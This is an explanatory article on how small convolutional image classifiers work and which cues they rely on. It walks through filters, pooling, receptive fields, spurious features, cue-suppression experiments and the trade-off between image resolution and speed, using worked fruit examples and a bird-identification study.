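# What small image classifiers detect: shape, colour, texture, image resolution and spurious features

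## How a small convolutional network turns pixels into a class

Image classification assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A convolutional neural network (CNN) does this by sliding small filters over the image and combining their responses into a score for each class. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the filters by adjusting them on labelled pictures until the right class tends to get the highest score. Kunihiko Fukushima built a forerunner, the Neocognitron, in 1980, and from 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained CNNs to read handwritten ZIP codes. According to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, CNNs remain a mainstay of computer vision alongside a newer design, the vision transformer.

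Much of the research on CNNs uses ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers usually resize to 224×224 pixels. A small CNN may have only tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, compared with many millions in a large one. Its input images are often no bigger than the 32×32 pixels of CIFAR-10, a standard set with 10 classes. It can still sort objects by their outline, colour or surface pattern. Which of these it uses depends on the task, the image size, the network and the training images. It can also learn to sort by something in the images that is unrelated to the objects.

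Suppose someone wants a program that sorts pictures of lemons, limes and bananas. Lemons and bananas are both yellow, and lemons and limes have nearly the same outline, so the result depends on which features the program uses.

### Pixels, filters and edges

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, for instance from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. Where the image shows lemon peel, the red and green values are high and the blue value is low. Resolution means the width and height in pixels, written N×N. A 32×32 colour image therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

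The simplest neural network for images would put these 3,072 numbers in one long list and give each its own weight. Dive into Deep Learning points out that such a network makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. Outlines and surface patterns consist of relationships between neighbouring pixels, so the network misses this information. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture by the same fixed rule and trained the network again, it would reach the same accuracy, although a person would see only static.

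Convolution calculates each output from a small patch of neighbouring pixels. It uses a filter, which is a small grid of weights, commonly 3×3. The program places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the nine products and one further number, the bias. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. The results form a new grid, the feature map. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that responds to the tip of a lemon in one corner of the picture also responds to it in another.

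*Build a CNN*, a programming exercise for students, begins with a filter whose weights pick out vertical edges:

```
-1   0   1
-2   0   2
-1   0   1
```

Take a greyscale picture of a lemon on a dark table, and a patch across the left edge of the fruit:

```
0.1   0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9   0.9
0.1   0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9   0.9
0.1   0.1   0.1   0.9   0.9   0.9
```

The filter first covers three columns of table. Its left column contributes −0.4 and its right column +0.4, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the right column of the filter lies on the lemon and contributes 0.9 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 3.6, so the sum is 3.2. The next step gives 3.2 again, and the last, with the filter wholly on the lemon, gives 0. The feature map is therefore 0, 3.2, 3.2, 0, with large values at the edge and zeros on either side. At the right-hand edge of the fruit, where bright changes to dark, the same filter gives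 −3.2. A horizontal edge gives 0 because the left and right columns of the filter cover equal values and cancel. The same filter turned by 90 degrees detects horizontal edges.

On a colour image, each filter has a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three channels, 27 weights in all, and the program sums over the channels, so a filter can respond to colour as well as to edges. A filter with positive weights on red and green and negative weights on blue gives a high value on anything yellow. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) show the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. They note that, after training, first-layer filters often match edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. Deeper layers are harder to picture, but they tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

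A 3×3 filter fits into only 30 positions across a 32-pixel row, so the map would shrink by two pixels at every layer. Padding the input with a border of zeros keeps the map at 32. After each convolution, the network replaces every negative value with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). *Building a CNN from Scratch* explains that without a step like this, two convolutions in a row would amount to a single linear operation, and the extra layer would add nothing. Because ReLU removes negative values, the edge filter above detects only the left side of the lemon, and a second filter with the signs reversed is needed for the right side.

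### Pooling

Between convolutions, the network shrinks its feature maps, usually by max pooling. Max pooling divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, so a block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a 6. This halves the map's width and height. Pooling has no weights to train.

Pooling reduces arithmetic and gives the network some tolerance to small shifts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* moves a single response of 1 across a 4×4 map. The pooled result stays the same when the response moves from the first column to the second, because both columns lie in one block, but it shifts when the response crosses into the next block at the third column. A one-pixel shift therefore has no effect on the pooled result for half of the starting positions.

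Max pooling discards exact position. For example, it turns a row of fine stripes, 1, 0, 1, 0, into 1, 1, which erases the stripes. A filter has to detect a pattern this fine before pooling for the network to use it.

### A network of 33,834 weights

The following small network takes 32×32 colour pictures and has one more convolution layer than the network in *Build a CNN*. Its three padded convolution layers have 16, 32 and 64 filters of size 3×3, and 2×2 max pooling follows each one. A linear layer then turns the result into scores for 10 classes.

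| Step | Output | Weights | Multiplications | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32×32×3 | – | – | 1 |
| Convolution, 16 filters | 32×32×16 | 448 | 442,368 | 3 |
| Max pooling | 16×16×16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 16×16×32 | 4,640 | 1,179,648 | 8 |
| Max pooling | 8×8×32 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 8×8×64 | 18,496 | 1,179,648 | 18 |
| Max pooling | 4×4×64 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
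| Linear layer | 10 scores | 10,250 | 10,240 | whole image |
| Total | | 33,834 | 2,811,904 | |

The weight counts include the biases. Each filter in the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and a bias, so the 16 filters have 16 × 28 = 448 in total. Filters in later layers span all the maps from the previous layer, so each filter has 3 × 3 × 16 + 1 = 145 in the second layer and 3 × 3 × 32 + 1 = 289 in the third. The last pooling leaves 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 values. The linear layer has one weight per value and a bias for each of the 10 classes, or 10 × 1,025 = 10,250 in total. Li and colleagues also show a network without convolution that connects all 3,072 input numbers to 100 units. That one layer has 307,200 weights, about nine times as many as the whole CNN.

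The number of multiplications depends on the number of positions as well as the number of weights, because the network applies each filter at every position. The first layer produces 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 values, each requiring 27 multiplications, for a total of 442,368. The third layer has four times as many filter weights as the second but needs the same number of multiplications, because its maps have a quarter as many positions. The whole network uses about 2.8 million multiplications per picture, and this number grows with the number of pixels.

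The last column of the table concerns how much of the picture a single unit can depend on. The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and the s terms are the strides of all earlier layers, where a stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step. The convolutions above have k = 3 and stride 1, and the poolings have k = 2 and stride 2. Starting from one pixel, the first convolution adds 2 pixels and the first pooling adds 1. After that pooling, neighbouring units are two input pixels apart, so the second convolution adds 2 × 2 = 4 and the second pooling adds 1 × 2 = 2. The spacing then doubles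 again, so the last convolution adds 8 and the last pooling adds 4. The total is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 22 pixels.

A 22×22 patch covers a little under half the area of a 32×32 picture. If a banana stretches from one side of the frame to the other, no unit in the last feature maps can depend on all of it, and only the linear layer combines its parts. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels on a unit falls off in a bell curve from the centre of the patch, and that the effective patch fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Pixels near the centre have more influence because they reach the unit by more paths through the network than pixels at the edge.

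### Loss and training

With three fruits instead of ten classes, the linear layer has only 3,075 weights, and the network has 26,659 in total. Suppose it gives one picture the scores 2.0 for lemon, 1.0 for lime and 0.1 for banana. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, giving 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

The loss measures how bad this answer is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the picture shows a lemon, the loss is −ln 0.66, about 0.42. If it shows a lime, the loss is 1.42. A network that always gave each fruit a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10. The loss is zero only when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1.

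Training starts from random weights and lowers the average loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* demonstrates this on a filter with two weights. The picture is a white field with a black band down the middle, and the desired output is that of the hand-made edge detector (1, −1), which gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white and 0 elsewhere. The program started from random weights and took ten steps, using only the picture and the desired output. The squared error fell from 16.5 after the second step to 0.27 after the tenth, when the filter was (1.04, −0.93).

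Training a classifier is harder than fitting a filter to a desired output for each pixel. Each picture is labelled only with a class, such as "lemon", with no information about what makes it a lemon. The program also has to calculate how each filter weight affects the loss through all the layers above it.

Random choices also affect the result of training. The textbook repeats the two-weight demonstration in other programming libraries, each with its own random start, and the filter ends at slightly different values, (0.99, −0.99) in one and (1.06, −0.91) in another. A number called the seed fixes the random choices for a training run, so repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

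A network can fit its training pictures closely and still do badly on new ones, so practitioners keep some pictures out of training. *Build a CNN* uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. It divides 60,000 of them into a training set of 54,000 and a validation set of 6,000, and keeps a separate test set for the end. The network trains on batches of 128 pictures, with one step per batch, so one pass through the training set, or epoch, takes 422 steps. After each of five epochs, the program measures the loss on the validation set, and at the end it restores the weights from the epoch where that loss was lowest. *Build a CNN* also uses the validation set to choose between the CNN and a network without convolution, then evaluates the chosen network once on the test set.

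A third set, the test set, is held back because choosing the best of many candidates by validation score partly rewards luck, which makes the winner's validation score somewhat too high. Test pictures play no part in the choice, so the test score avoids this bias. It may still be misleading if all three sets come from the same collection, because any quirk that runs through the collection is also in the test set.

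### Shape, texture, colour and spurious features

A cue is a kind of visual information that can indicate the class. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shape, texture and colour. Shape is the arrangement of contours. Global shape is the outline of the whole object, such as the crescent of a banana, and local shape is the form of its parts, such as the small knob at the end of a lemon. Texture is a fine pattern that repeats across a surface, such as the pitting of lemon peel. Colour is hue, such as the green of a lime, regardless of its position in the picture or the pattern it forms. A single pit in lemon peel has its own contour, but a few hundred pits make a texture, so the line between local shape and texture depends partly on scale and repetition.

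A spurious feature is something in the pictures that goes with the class in the training data but has nothing to do with what the class means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the birds' own characteristics. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, both in nature and in photographs, but the background is spurious for this task because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is also spurious, though that link comes only from the way someone gathered the pictures. Spurious features are also called shortcuts, but Steinmann and colleagues use that word only when a model actually relies on one.

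Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be spurious.

In the fruit example, suppose the photographer put every lime on a blue plate and every lemon and banana on a white one. The plate's blue colour is then a spurious feature. If tests showed that the trained network relies on colour, we would still not know whether it sorts by the green of the limes or the blue of the plate.

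## Deciding whether shape, colour or texture separates the classes

It helps to identify which cue separates the classes before choosing an image size or a network, because shrinking a picture destroys some cues and barely affects others. For the three fruits, simple arithmetic is enough to identify the cue.

### How far one cue can go

In a dataset with equal numbers of lemons, limes and bananas, a classifier that receives only each fruit's outline can identify every banana. Lemons and limes have the same outline, so it mislabels half of them, and its maximum accuracy is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, or 67%. A classifier that receives only each fruit's average colour has the same maximum, because it can identify every lime but can't distinguish lemons from bananas, which are both yellow. With both outline and colour, the maximum is 100%, because each kind of fruit has a unique combination of the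 two.

The same reasoning works for any cue. For each value v that the cue can take, the best rule names the class c that is most common among pictures with that value:

ceiling = Σᵥ max_c P(c, v)

Here P(c, v) is the share of all pictures that belong to class c and have value v. Texture groups the fruits exactly as outline does, because lemon and lime peel are both pitted and banana peel is smooth.

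| Cues available | Fruits that look alike | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | lemon and lime | 67% |
| Texture | lemon and lime | 67% |
| Average colour | lemon and banana | 67% |
| Outline and texture | lemon and lime | 67% |
| Outline and colour | none | 100% |
| Texture and colour | none | 100% |

Adding texture to outline doesn't improve accuracy here, because both cues fail to separate the same pair of fruits. Texture and colour together reach 100% without outline, so a network that sorts these fruits perfectly may have learned nothing about their outlines.

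The accuracy ceilings depend on the mix of classes. With 80 lemons, 10 limes and 10 bananas, outline alone allows 90%, but a program that always answers "lemon" already scores 80%. The ceilings also depend on how much the fruit varies within each class. With equal numbers of each fruit, if one lime in ten has ripened to yellow, colour and outline together allow only 97%, because a yellow lime matches a lemon on both.

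### What shrinking removes

Downsampling makes an image smaller by replacing groups of pixels with fewer pixels, often by averaging each group. Take a surface with vertical stripes two pixels wide, with values 0 and 200. Every row of the picture is the same:

```
original:            0   0 200 200   0   0 200 200
half the width:      0     200       0     200
a quarter:             100             100
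```

At a quarter of the width, each new pixel averages one dark and one bright stripe, so the surface has a uniform brightness of 100. This removes the texture but preserves the average brightness. In a colour picture, each channel is averaged in the same way, so the average colour is also preserved. A fine pattern of colours is lost, because narrow stripes of red and green average to a dark yellow that was not in the original. A large outline remains visible, though its edge becomes coarser.

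A repeating pattern generally needs at least two pixels per period, one for its bright part and one for its dark part. This minimum is called the Nyquist limit. The stripes above have a period of four pixels, so halving the picture brings them exactly to the limit. They survive only if the pixel groups line up with them. If the row began one pixel later, as 0, 200, 200, 0, every pair would average to 100 and the stripes would disappear at half size. In practice, a pattern needs somewhat more than two pixels per period.

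A pattern beyond the limit can also turn into a different pattern, an effect known as aliasing. Suppose a program shrinks the striped picture threefold by keeping every third pixel. The row becomes 0, 200, 200, 0, 0, 200, 200, 0, which looks like clean stripes three times as wide as the real ones. Averaging groups of three gives 67, 67, 133, 133, which keeps the false stripes at a third of the contrast. Budka, Wahid-Ul-Ashraf and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multilabel CNN for Forensic Footwear Impression Descriptor Identification*, found this problem in police images of shoe prints. Straight bars in the sole pattern came out angled at the lowest resolution with all three shrinking methods they compared. Keeping the nearest pixel, the method closest to skipping, produced the picture that differed most from the others. A false pattern may be worse than a blank area for a network that has to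 report whether a sole has bars, zigzags or lattices.

Shrinking a photograph of fruit removes the smallest cues first. Suppose a lemon is 400 pixels long in a 448×448 photograph, the knob at its end is 40 pixels wide, and the pits in its peel are 8 pixels apart. At 112×112, the pits are 2 pixels apart, the smallest spacing the image can show. At 32×32, they would be about half a pixel apart, so they disappear. The knob is then 3 pixels wide, barely enough to show its shape, but the whole lemon is still 29 pixels long and its colour has hardly changed. A classifier can therefore use outline and colour to separate lemons, limes and bananas at 32×32, but it could not tell a smooth-skinned variety of lemon from a pitted one.

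### How people manage with tiny pictures

*80 million tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2008) measured how well people recognise scenes in shrunken pictures. Six people sorted 585 colour pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, forest and street, and six others did the same in greyscale. The pictures had 8×8, 16×16, 32×32, 64×64 or 256×256 pixels, and were enlarged smoothly so that blocky pixels would not interfere with recognition. In colour, people were more than 80% correct at 32×32, only 7% below their result at 256×256, with one sixty-fourth of the pixels. Below 32×32 their accuracy fell quickly. The greyscale group needed about 64×64 pixels for similar accuracy.

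Colour thus made up for having a quarter as many pixels. The colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, close to the 4,096 in the greyscale one.

These results are for whole scenes, which give more clues than a single object does. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, reports that people could name four or five objects in a 32×32 scene with 80% accuracy, although they could not recognise some of those objects when they saw them cut out. They inferred the objects from their surroundings, which a lemon on a bare table lacks. Fergus and Torralba, in *Object recognition in small images*, note that 32×32 pictures lack the texture that many recognition algorithms of the time relied on, which pushed recognition towards context.

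How much a picture can shrink also depends on the classes. In *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) gave trained classifiers a coarse version of each picture first, and the full version only when the classifier's confidence was low. This cut the data used by 85% on photographs of house numbers and by 56% on Fashion-MNIST, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy on each. On CIFAR-10 it increased the data used and lowered accuracy. The house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures are both 32×32 in colour, but a digit is one large, simple form, while CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles in many positions and settings. At that size, the features that separate a cat from a dog are only a few pixels wide. The classifiers had trained on sharp pictures, so the unfamiliar blur may also explain part of the failure on CIFAR-10.

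### Suppressing one cue at a time

The cues that distinguish fruits are easy to list, but it is harder to tell which cue matters in tissue samples or satellite pictures, so an experiment helps. Burgert and colleagues tested trained networks on pictures with one cue weakened at a time and measured how far accuracy fell.

Cutting each picture into a grid of square patches and shuffling them weakens shape. A 3×3 grid breaks up the outline of the whole object but leaves many parts intact, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts. Smoothing the picture with a bilateral filter weakens texture. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving most weight to those of similar value. For example, faint variation in a lemon's peel fades, but the strong edge between the lemon and the table stays. Converting the picture to greyscale weakens colour.

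None of these operations is perfectly selective. On 800 ImageNet pictures, shuffling a 6×6 grid left the team's measures of fine detail unchanged and cut its measures of shape to 18% of their original value. Smoothing left about half of the fine detail and removed 20% of the shape. Shuffling also introduces straight edges where unrelated patches meet. To measure the effect of these edges, the team drew them on otherwise intact pictures. With an 8×8 grid, the accuracy of a ResNet50, a 50-layer CNN, fell to 0.54 with the lines alone and to 0.07 with shuffling. The loss from shuffling is therefore mostly due to the broken arrangement, but the lines alone also lower accuracy considerably, so a drop after fine shuffling overstates how much the network depends on shape.

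To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, the team rescaled the results:

relative accuracy = (suppressed accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose a fruit classifier gets 95% of the original pictures right and 64% of the greyscale ones. Chance is 33%, so its accuracy above chance falls from 62 points to 31, which gives a relative accuracy of 0.5.

### Everyday, medical and satellite pictures

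Burgert and colleagues applied this test to a ResNet50 on fifteen datasets, five from each of three fields, and the most important cue differed between the fields.

On everyday photographs (ImageNet and sets of flowers, pets and mixed objects), shuffling reduced accuracy by far the most, especially with small patches, so the networks relied most on local shape. Converting images to greyscale had little effect. Smoothing also had little effect on average, but on ImageNet it reduced mean relative accuracy over the 1,000 classes to 0.62, compared with 0.24 for 6×6 shuffling. For 88% of the classes, the network depended more on local shape than on texture. The classes least dependent on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have conspicuous repeating patterns. Across the everyday datasets, when two cues were suppressed together, accuracy held up best with only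 shape remaining, fell further with only texture, and almost disappeared with only colour.

Converting medical images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most datasets. This makes sense for tissue samples, which pathologists stain so that colour reveals their structure. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are already greyscale. Smoothing the images to remove texture moderately affected the results for tissue samples and blood cells, but barely affected those for retinas and skin lesions. The retina result is weaker evidence, because that network classified only 58% of the original images correctly and so had learned little that smoothing could disrupt.

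Reliance on texture was clearest for satellite and aerial pictures. Smoothing cut accuracy substantially on all five datasets. Greyscale also reduced accuracy, while shuffling reduced it less than on everyday photographs. Fields and residential districts have a characteristic pattern rather than a characteristic outline, and shuffling preserves much of that pattern.

The main results for everyday photographs other than ImageNet came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When the team also tested satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet, smoothing and greyscale did up to 20% less damage, but the overall pattern stayed the same. All the pictures were at least 224×224 pixels, so the results do not carry over directly to a small classifier. Shrinking aerial photographs to 32×32, for example, may remove the cue those networks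 relied on most.

### Cheap tests with one cue

Suppressing a cue shows whether a particular trained network uses it, but that network may ignore a cue that would have been sufficient. Training a classifier on one cue alone shows how well that cue can separate the classes. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) does this for the related task of assigning a class to every pixel. Networks trained on shape alone did about as well as networks trained on texture alone, and networks trained on shape and colour together did surprisingly well. Shape was the better cue for small objects and for pixels along an object's border.

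For a small project, three quick classifiers give most of this information. One uses a colour histogram, which ignores the position of pixels. Dividing each channel into four levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible colours, and the histogram records the fraction of pixels with each one. A linear classifier on these 64 numbers needs only 195 weights for three fruits and trains in seconds.

A shape test involves training the small CNN on silhouettes, in which each fruit is black and everything else is white. If the background is plain, a brightness threshold can produce the silhouettes; otherwise someone has to trace a few hundred fruits by hand.

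One way to test texture is to cut greyscale versions of the pictures into small patches, train a network to identify the fruit from a single patch, and average its predictions over all the patches of a picture. The average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so the fruit's overall outline can't help. Short pieces of contour within a patch still can, so the method tests texture and local shape together.

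Which classes a classifier confuses is more informative than its score. On the fruits, the histogram and silhouette classifiers should both reach about 67%, but they would confuse different pairs, which suggests that a network using both cues can do better than either. Running the tests at two image sizes also shows which cues remain usable in smaller images. If the patch classifier does well at 224×224 but falls to near chance at 32×32, while the silhouette classifier's accuracy barely changes, the task can be done at 32×32 only if outline or colour is enough to separate the classes.

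A high score shows that the cue is sufficient on these pictures, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is insufficient, because a better classifier might score higher using the same cue. The histogram also counts the plate's pixels, so it is worth computing a second one from the fruit alone, using the silhouettes to select the fruit's pixels.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, built a task that brightness alone almost solves. Each 128×128 greyscale picture contains one grey circle among dozens of small squares, and the circle's brightness decides the class. One class covers brightness levels 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240, so knowing whether the circle is dark or light is not enough. The larger of two networks reached 98.2% accuracy. When the pixels were scrambled, which removed the circle, a network of the same design still reached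 97.6%. The circle fills between 5% and 34% of the picture with a single shade, so that shade stands out in a count of pixel values even after scrambling. For a much smaller network, with only two filters in its first layer, scrambling lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. How much shape helped beyond brightness therefore depended on the network as well as on the pictures.

### What greyscale input gains and loses

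If colour does not separate the classes, greyscale input is useful mainly because it stops the network from learning from an irrelevant hue, such as the blue of a plate, although the network can still learn from the plate's brightness. Greyscale input also has a third as many numbers, but the saving is small for the network of 33,834 weights described earlier. Only the first layer shrinks, from 448 weights to 160, and the total number of multiplications falls by about 10%.

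The loss is severe when colour matters. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A lemon with RGB values (230, 210, 60) has a brightness of 199, and a lime with (110, 160, 50) has a brightness of 133. A network could still separate them under constant light, but a shadow that lowers the lemon's RGB values by a third gives it the same brightness as the lime. In mixed lighting, greyscale brings the fruit classifier back towards its 67% ceiling.

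Fashion-MNIST is a greyscale task in which colour has little to do with the class. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made its 70,000 pictures from product photographs on the website of Zalando, an online clothing shop. Each picture is 28×28 pixels and shows one item. The ten labels, such as trouser, bag and shirt, come from silhouette codes that Zalando's fashion experts assign by hand. The team left out white garments because these barely stood out from the light background. They shrank 51×73-pixel thumbnails by skipping rows and columns, which can turn fine stripes into false ones.

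Simple methods do well on these pictures. Xiao and colleagues report 84% accuracy for a linear classifier on the raw pixels and 90% for a support vector machine, an older method without convolution. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained two large CNNs on the same data. GoogLeNet, with 6 million weights, reached 89.7% at best, no better than the support vector machine. A version of VGG16 with 90 million weights reached 93.0%.

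The classifiers tend to confuse clothes with similar outlines. Out of 1,000 test pictures per class, the VGG16 version recognised all the sandals, 983 of the trousers and 980 of the bags, but it mistook 104 shirts for T-shirts, 52 for pullovers and 38 for coats. GoogLeNet recognised only 670 shirts and 759 coats, and it labelled 132 of the coats as shirts. *Tensor-based algorithms for image classification* (2019), which uses much simpler classifiers and no CNN, also found shirts the hardest class and trousers and bags the easiest. It suggests that trousers and bags are easier because their shapes are distinctive. But its classifier for coats responded to a zip and pockets, which are inside the outline.

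Colour would probably help little with these errors, since shirts and T-shirts both come in every colour. The missing cue is more likely local shape that was lost when the images were shrunk. If a shirt 75 cm long fills the 28 rows, each pixel covers 2.7 cm of cloth. A button 1 cm wide is less than half a pixel across, and a row of buttons down the front is at best a faint line. At 224×224, the same button would be three pixels wide. More pixels would not remove every confusion. *Tensor-based algorithms for image classification* attributes the trouble with shirts to ambiguity in the definition of the category, and a sharper image would not help where the experts' own line between a shirt and a light coat is unclear.

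## Choosing the image size: accuracy, running time and training time

A larger image keeps smaller details but needs more computation. Doubling the width and height quadruples the multiplications in the convolution layers and the size of the feature maps, which then take up more memory. The network of 33,834 weights described earlier needs 2.8 million multiplications at 32×32, 11.2 million at 64×64 and 138 million at 224×224.

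The filters have the same number of weights at any image size, but the linear layer needs more weights as the last feature maps get larger. At 224×224 it would need 501,770 weights, compared with 23,584 in all the convolution layers together. Networks for large images usually avoid this growth with global average pooling, which replaces each of the last maps with its average. The linear layer would then have 650 weights at any image size.

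By this arithmetic, a classifier should take about 49 times as long at 224×224 as at 32×32. Measured times often differ far less.

### Six birds of prey at 14 image sizes

Wind farm operators want to identify protected birds early enough to stop a turbine, but a bird a kilometre away may fill only a few tens of pixels of the camera image. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, measured accuracy and running time for this task at 14 image sizes, from 16×16 to 224×224 in steps of 16 pixels. The classes were six birds of prey, including the golden eagle, the white-tailed eagle and the northern goshawk. Nishikawa used 12,519 photographs and six networks. Three were CNNs and three were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Training each network at each size with 30 seeds produced 2,520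 models.

These are the results for ResNet50, with an estimate of the time to classify one bird on a small computer suited to a camera station:

| Image size | Pixels relative to 32×32 | Test accuracy | Time per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1 | 80.5% | 1.16 ms |
| 64×64 | 4 | 86.1% | 1.38 ms |
| 112×112 | 12 | 89.8% | 1.85 ms |
| 224×224 | 49 | 92.1% | 3.08 ms |

Doubling the side from 32 to 64 pixels added 5.6 points of accuracy, while doubling it from 112 to 224 added only 2.3.

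All these networks were trained and tested at the same image size, which matters a great deal for CNNs. Nishikawa also tested the networks trained at 224×224 on pictures that had been shrunk and then enlarged back to 224×224. ResNet50 scored 23.9% on pictures that had been shrunk to 16×16, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing, but 71.7% when it was trained on 16×16 pictures. The next table shows how many points each network gained or lost by training at the small size.

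| Network | 16×16 | 32×32 | 48×48 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV4 (CNN) | +38.0 | +33.5 | +18.0 | +2.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (CNN) | +37.2 | +27.1 | +15.2 | +1.4 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | +47.8 | +33.2 | +19.6 | +3.4 |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | +25.4 | +3.3 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| DINOv2-L (large transformer) | +11.3 | −4.2 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| DINOv3-L (large transformer) | +7.0 | −10.7 | −5.8 | −0.9 |

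The two large transformers gained accuracy at 16×16 but mostly lost it at larger sizes. Nishikawa suggests that training on small pictures damages what these networks learned in pretraining, but did not test this. The number of patches may also contribute to the loss. DINOv3-L uses 16×16-pixel patches, so it receives only four from a 32×32 picture, but 196 if the picture is first enlarged to 224×224. The two procedures differ in the network's input size as well as its training, so the table does not isolate the effect of retraining.

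The practical risk in choosing an image size for a CNN is testing small images on a network trained on large ones. When trained on large images, the three CNNs needed test images of 112 to 128 pixels to stay within five points of their accuracy at 224×224. When trained at each size, they needed only 80 to 96 pixels.

The exact sizes may not apply to other tasks, or even to real wind farms. Nishikawa shrank photographs taken mostly by amateur birdwatchers and other photographers, and these lack the motion blur and flight poses of distant birds filmed by a surveillance camera.

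### Why running time grows more slowly than the number of pixels

A 224×224 picture has 196 times as many pixels as a 16×16 one. On the small computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, the time on the graphics processor (GPU) rose by a factor of only 1.48 to 2.71, depending on the network. For ResNet50 it went from 0.996 to 1.858 milliseconds. A straight line through these two measurements gives

time ≈ 0.99 ms + 0.017 ms × (N² / 1,000)

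The formula predicts 1.21 ms at 112×112, close to the measured 1.16 ms. The first term is a fixed time per picture, which makes up more than half the total even at 224×224. At 64×64 it is about 93% of the total, so shrinking the picture further saves almost no time on this GPU.

A GPU performs many multiplications at once, and a single small picture does not require enough of them to use it fully. Nishikawa found that the GPU was only 44–68% in use during classification. Starting each layer's calculation and moving data through memory also take time, much of which does not depend on the size of the picture.

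Once the GPU has enough work, time follows the pixel count more closely. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) reports training times for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Going from 128×128 to 224×224 tripled the number of pixels but raised the training time only from 112 to 134 hours. Going from 224×224 to 384×384 nearly tripled the pixels again and raised the training time to 349 hours, 2.6 times as long. On a simple processor that does few calculations in parallel, doubling the image's width and height would probably also come closer to quadrupling the time.

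Running time includes loading and resizing each picture as well as running the network. Nishikawa measured two ways of loading and resizing pictures for MobileNetV4. In the first, the program opened a separate image file for every bird, as a typical test script does. Decoding the file took 2.67 ms and resizing took 1.95 ms, whatever the final size. In the second, the full camera frame was already in memory because another program had used it to find the birds, so the classifier only had to cut out the bird, shrink it and rescale the pixel values.

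| Source of the picture | Total at 224×224 | Total at 80×80 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image file | 7.40 ms | 6.41 ms | 13.5% |
| Frame already in memory | 2.65 ms | 1.42 ms | 46.2% |

The network and the GPU were the same in both cases. Small pictures nearly halve the time on a working camera, but someone who timed the classifier with a test script would conclude that they hardly help. The second row is an estimate made by adding separately measured times, and it leaves out the time spent finding the birds.

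Larger images and better networks both take more running time, so a time limit can force a choice between them. At 112×112, replacing ResNet50 with DINOv2-L raised accuracy by 5.9 points but took 7.7 times as long. Keeping ResNet50 and doubling the image's side to 224 pixels added 2.3 points and took 1.7 times as long. Of these two changes, only the larger image is fast enough if the limit is 3 or 4 ms.

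### How many pixels the object covers

The size of the picture matters less than the number of pixels on the object itself. Nishikawa gives the formula

N = f × S / D

where N is the width of the object in pixels, S its real width, D its distance from the camera and f the focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels over a field of view of 2.3 degrees, f is about 95,600. A bird with a wingspan of 1.5 metres then covers 287 pixels at 500 metres and 143 at one kilometre. Because N and D are inversely proportional, a classifier that needs 112 pixels instead of 224 can work at twice the distance, about 1,280 metres instead of 640.

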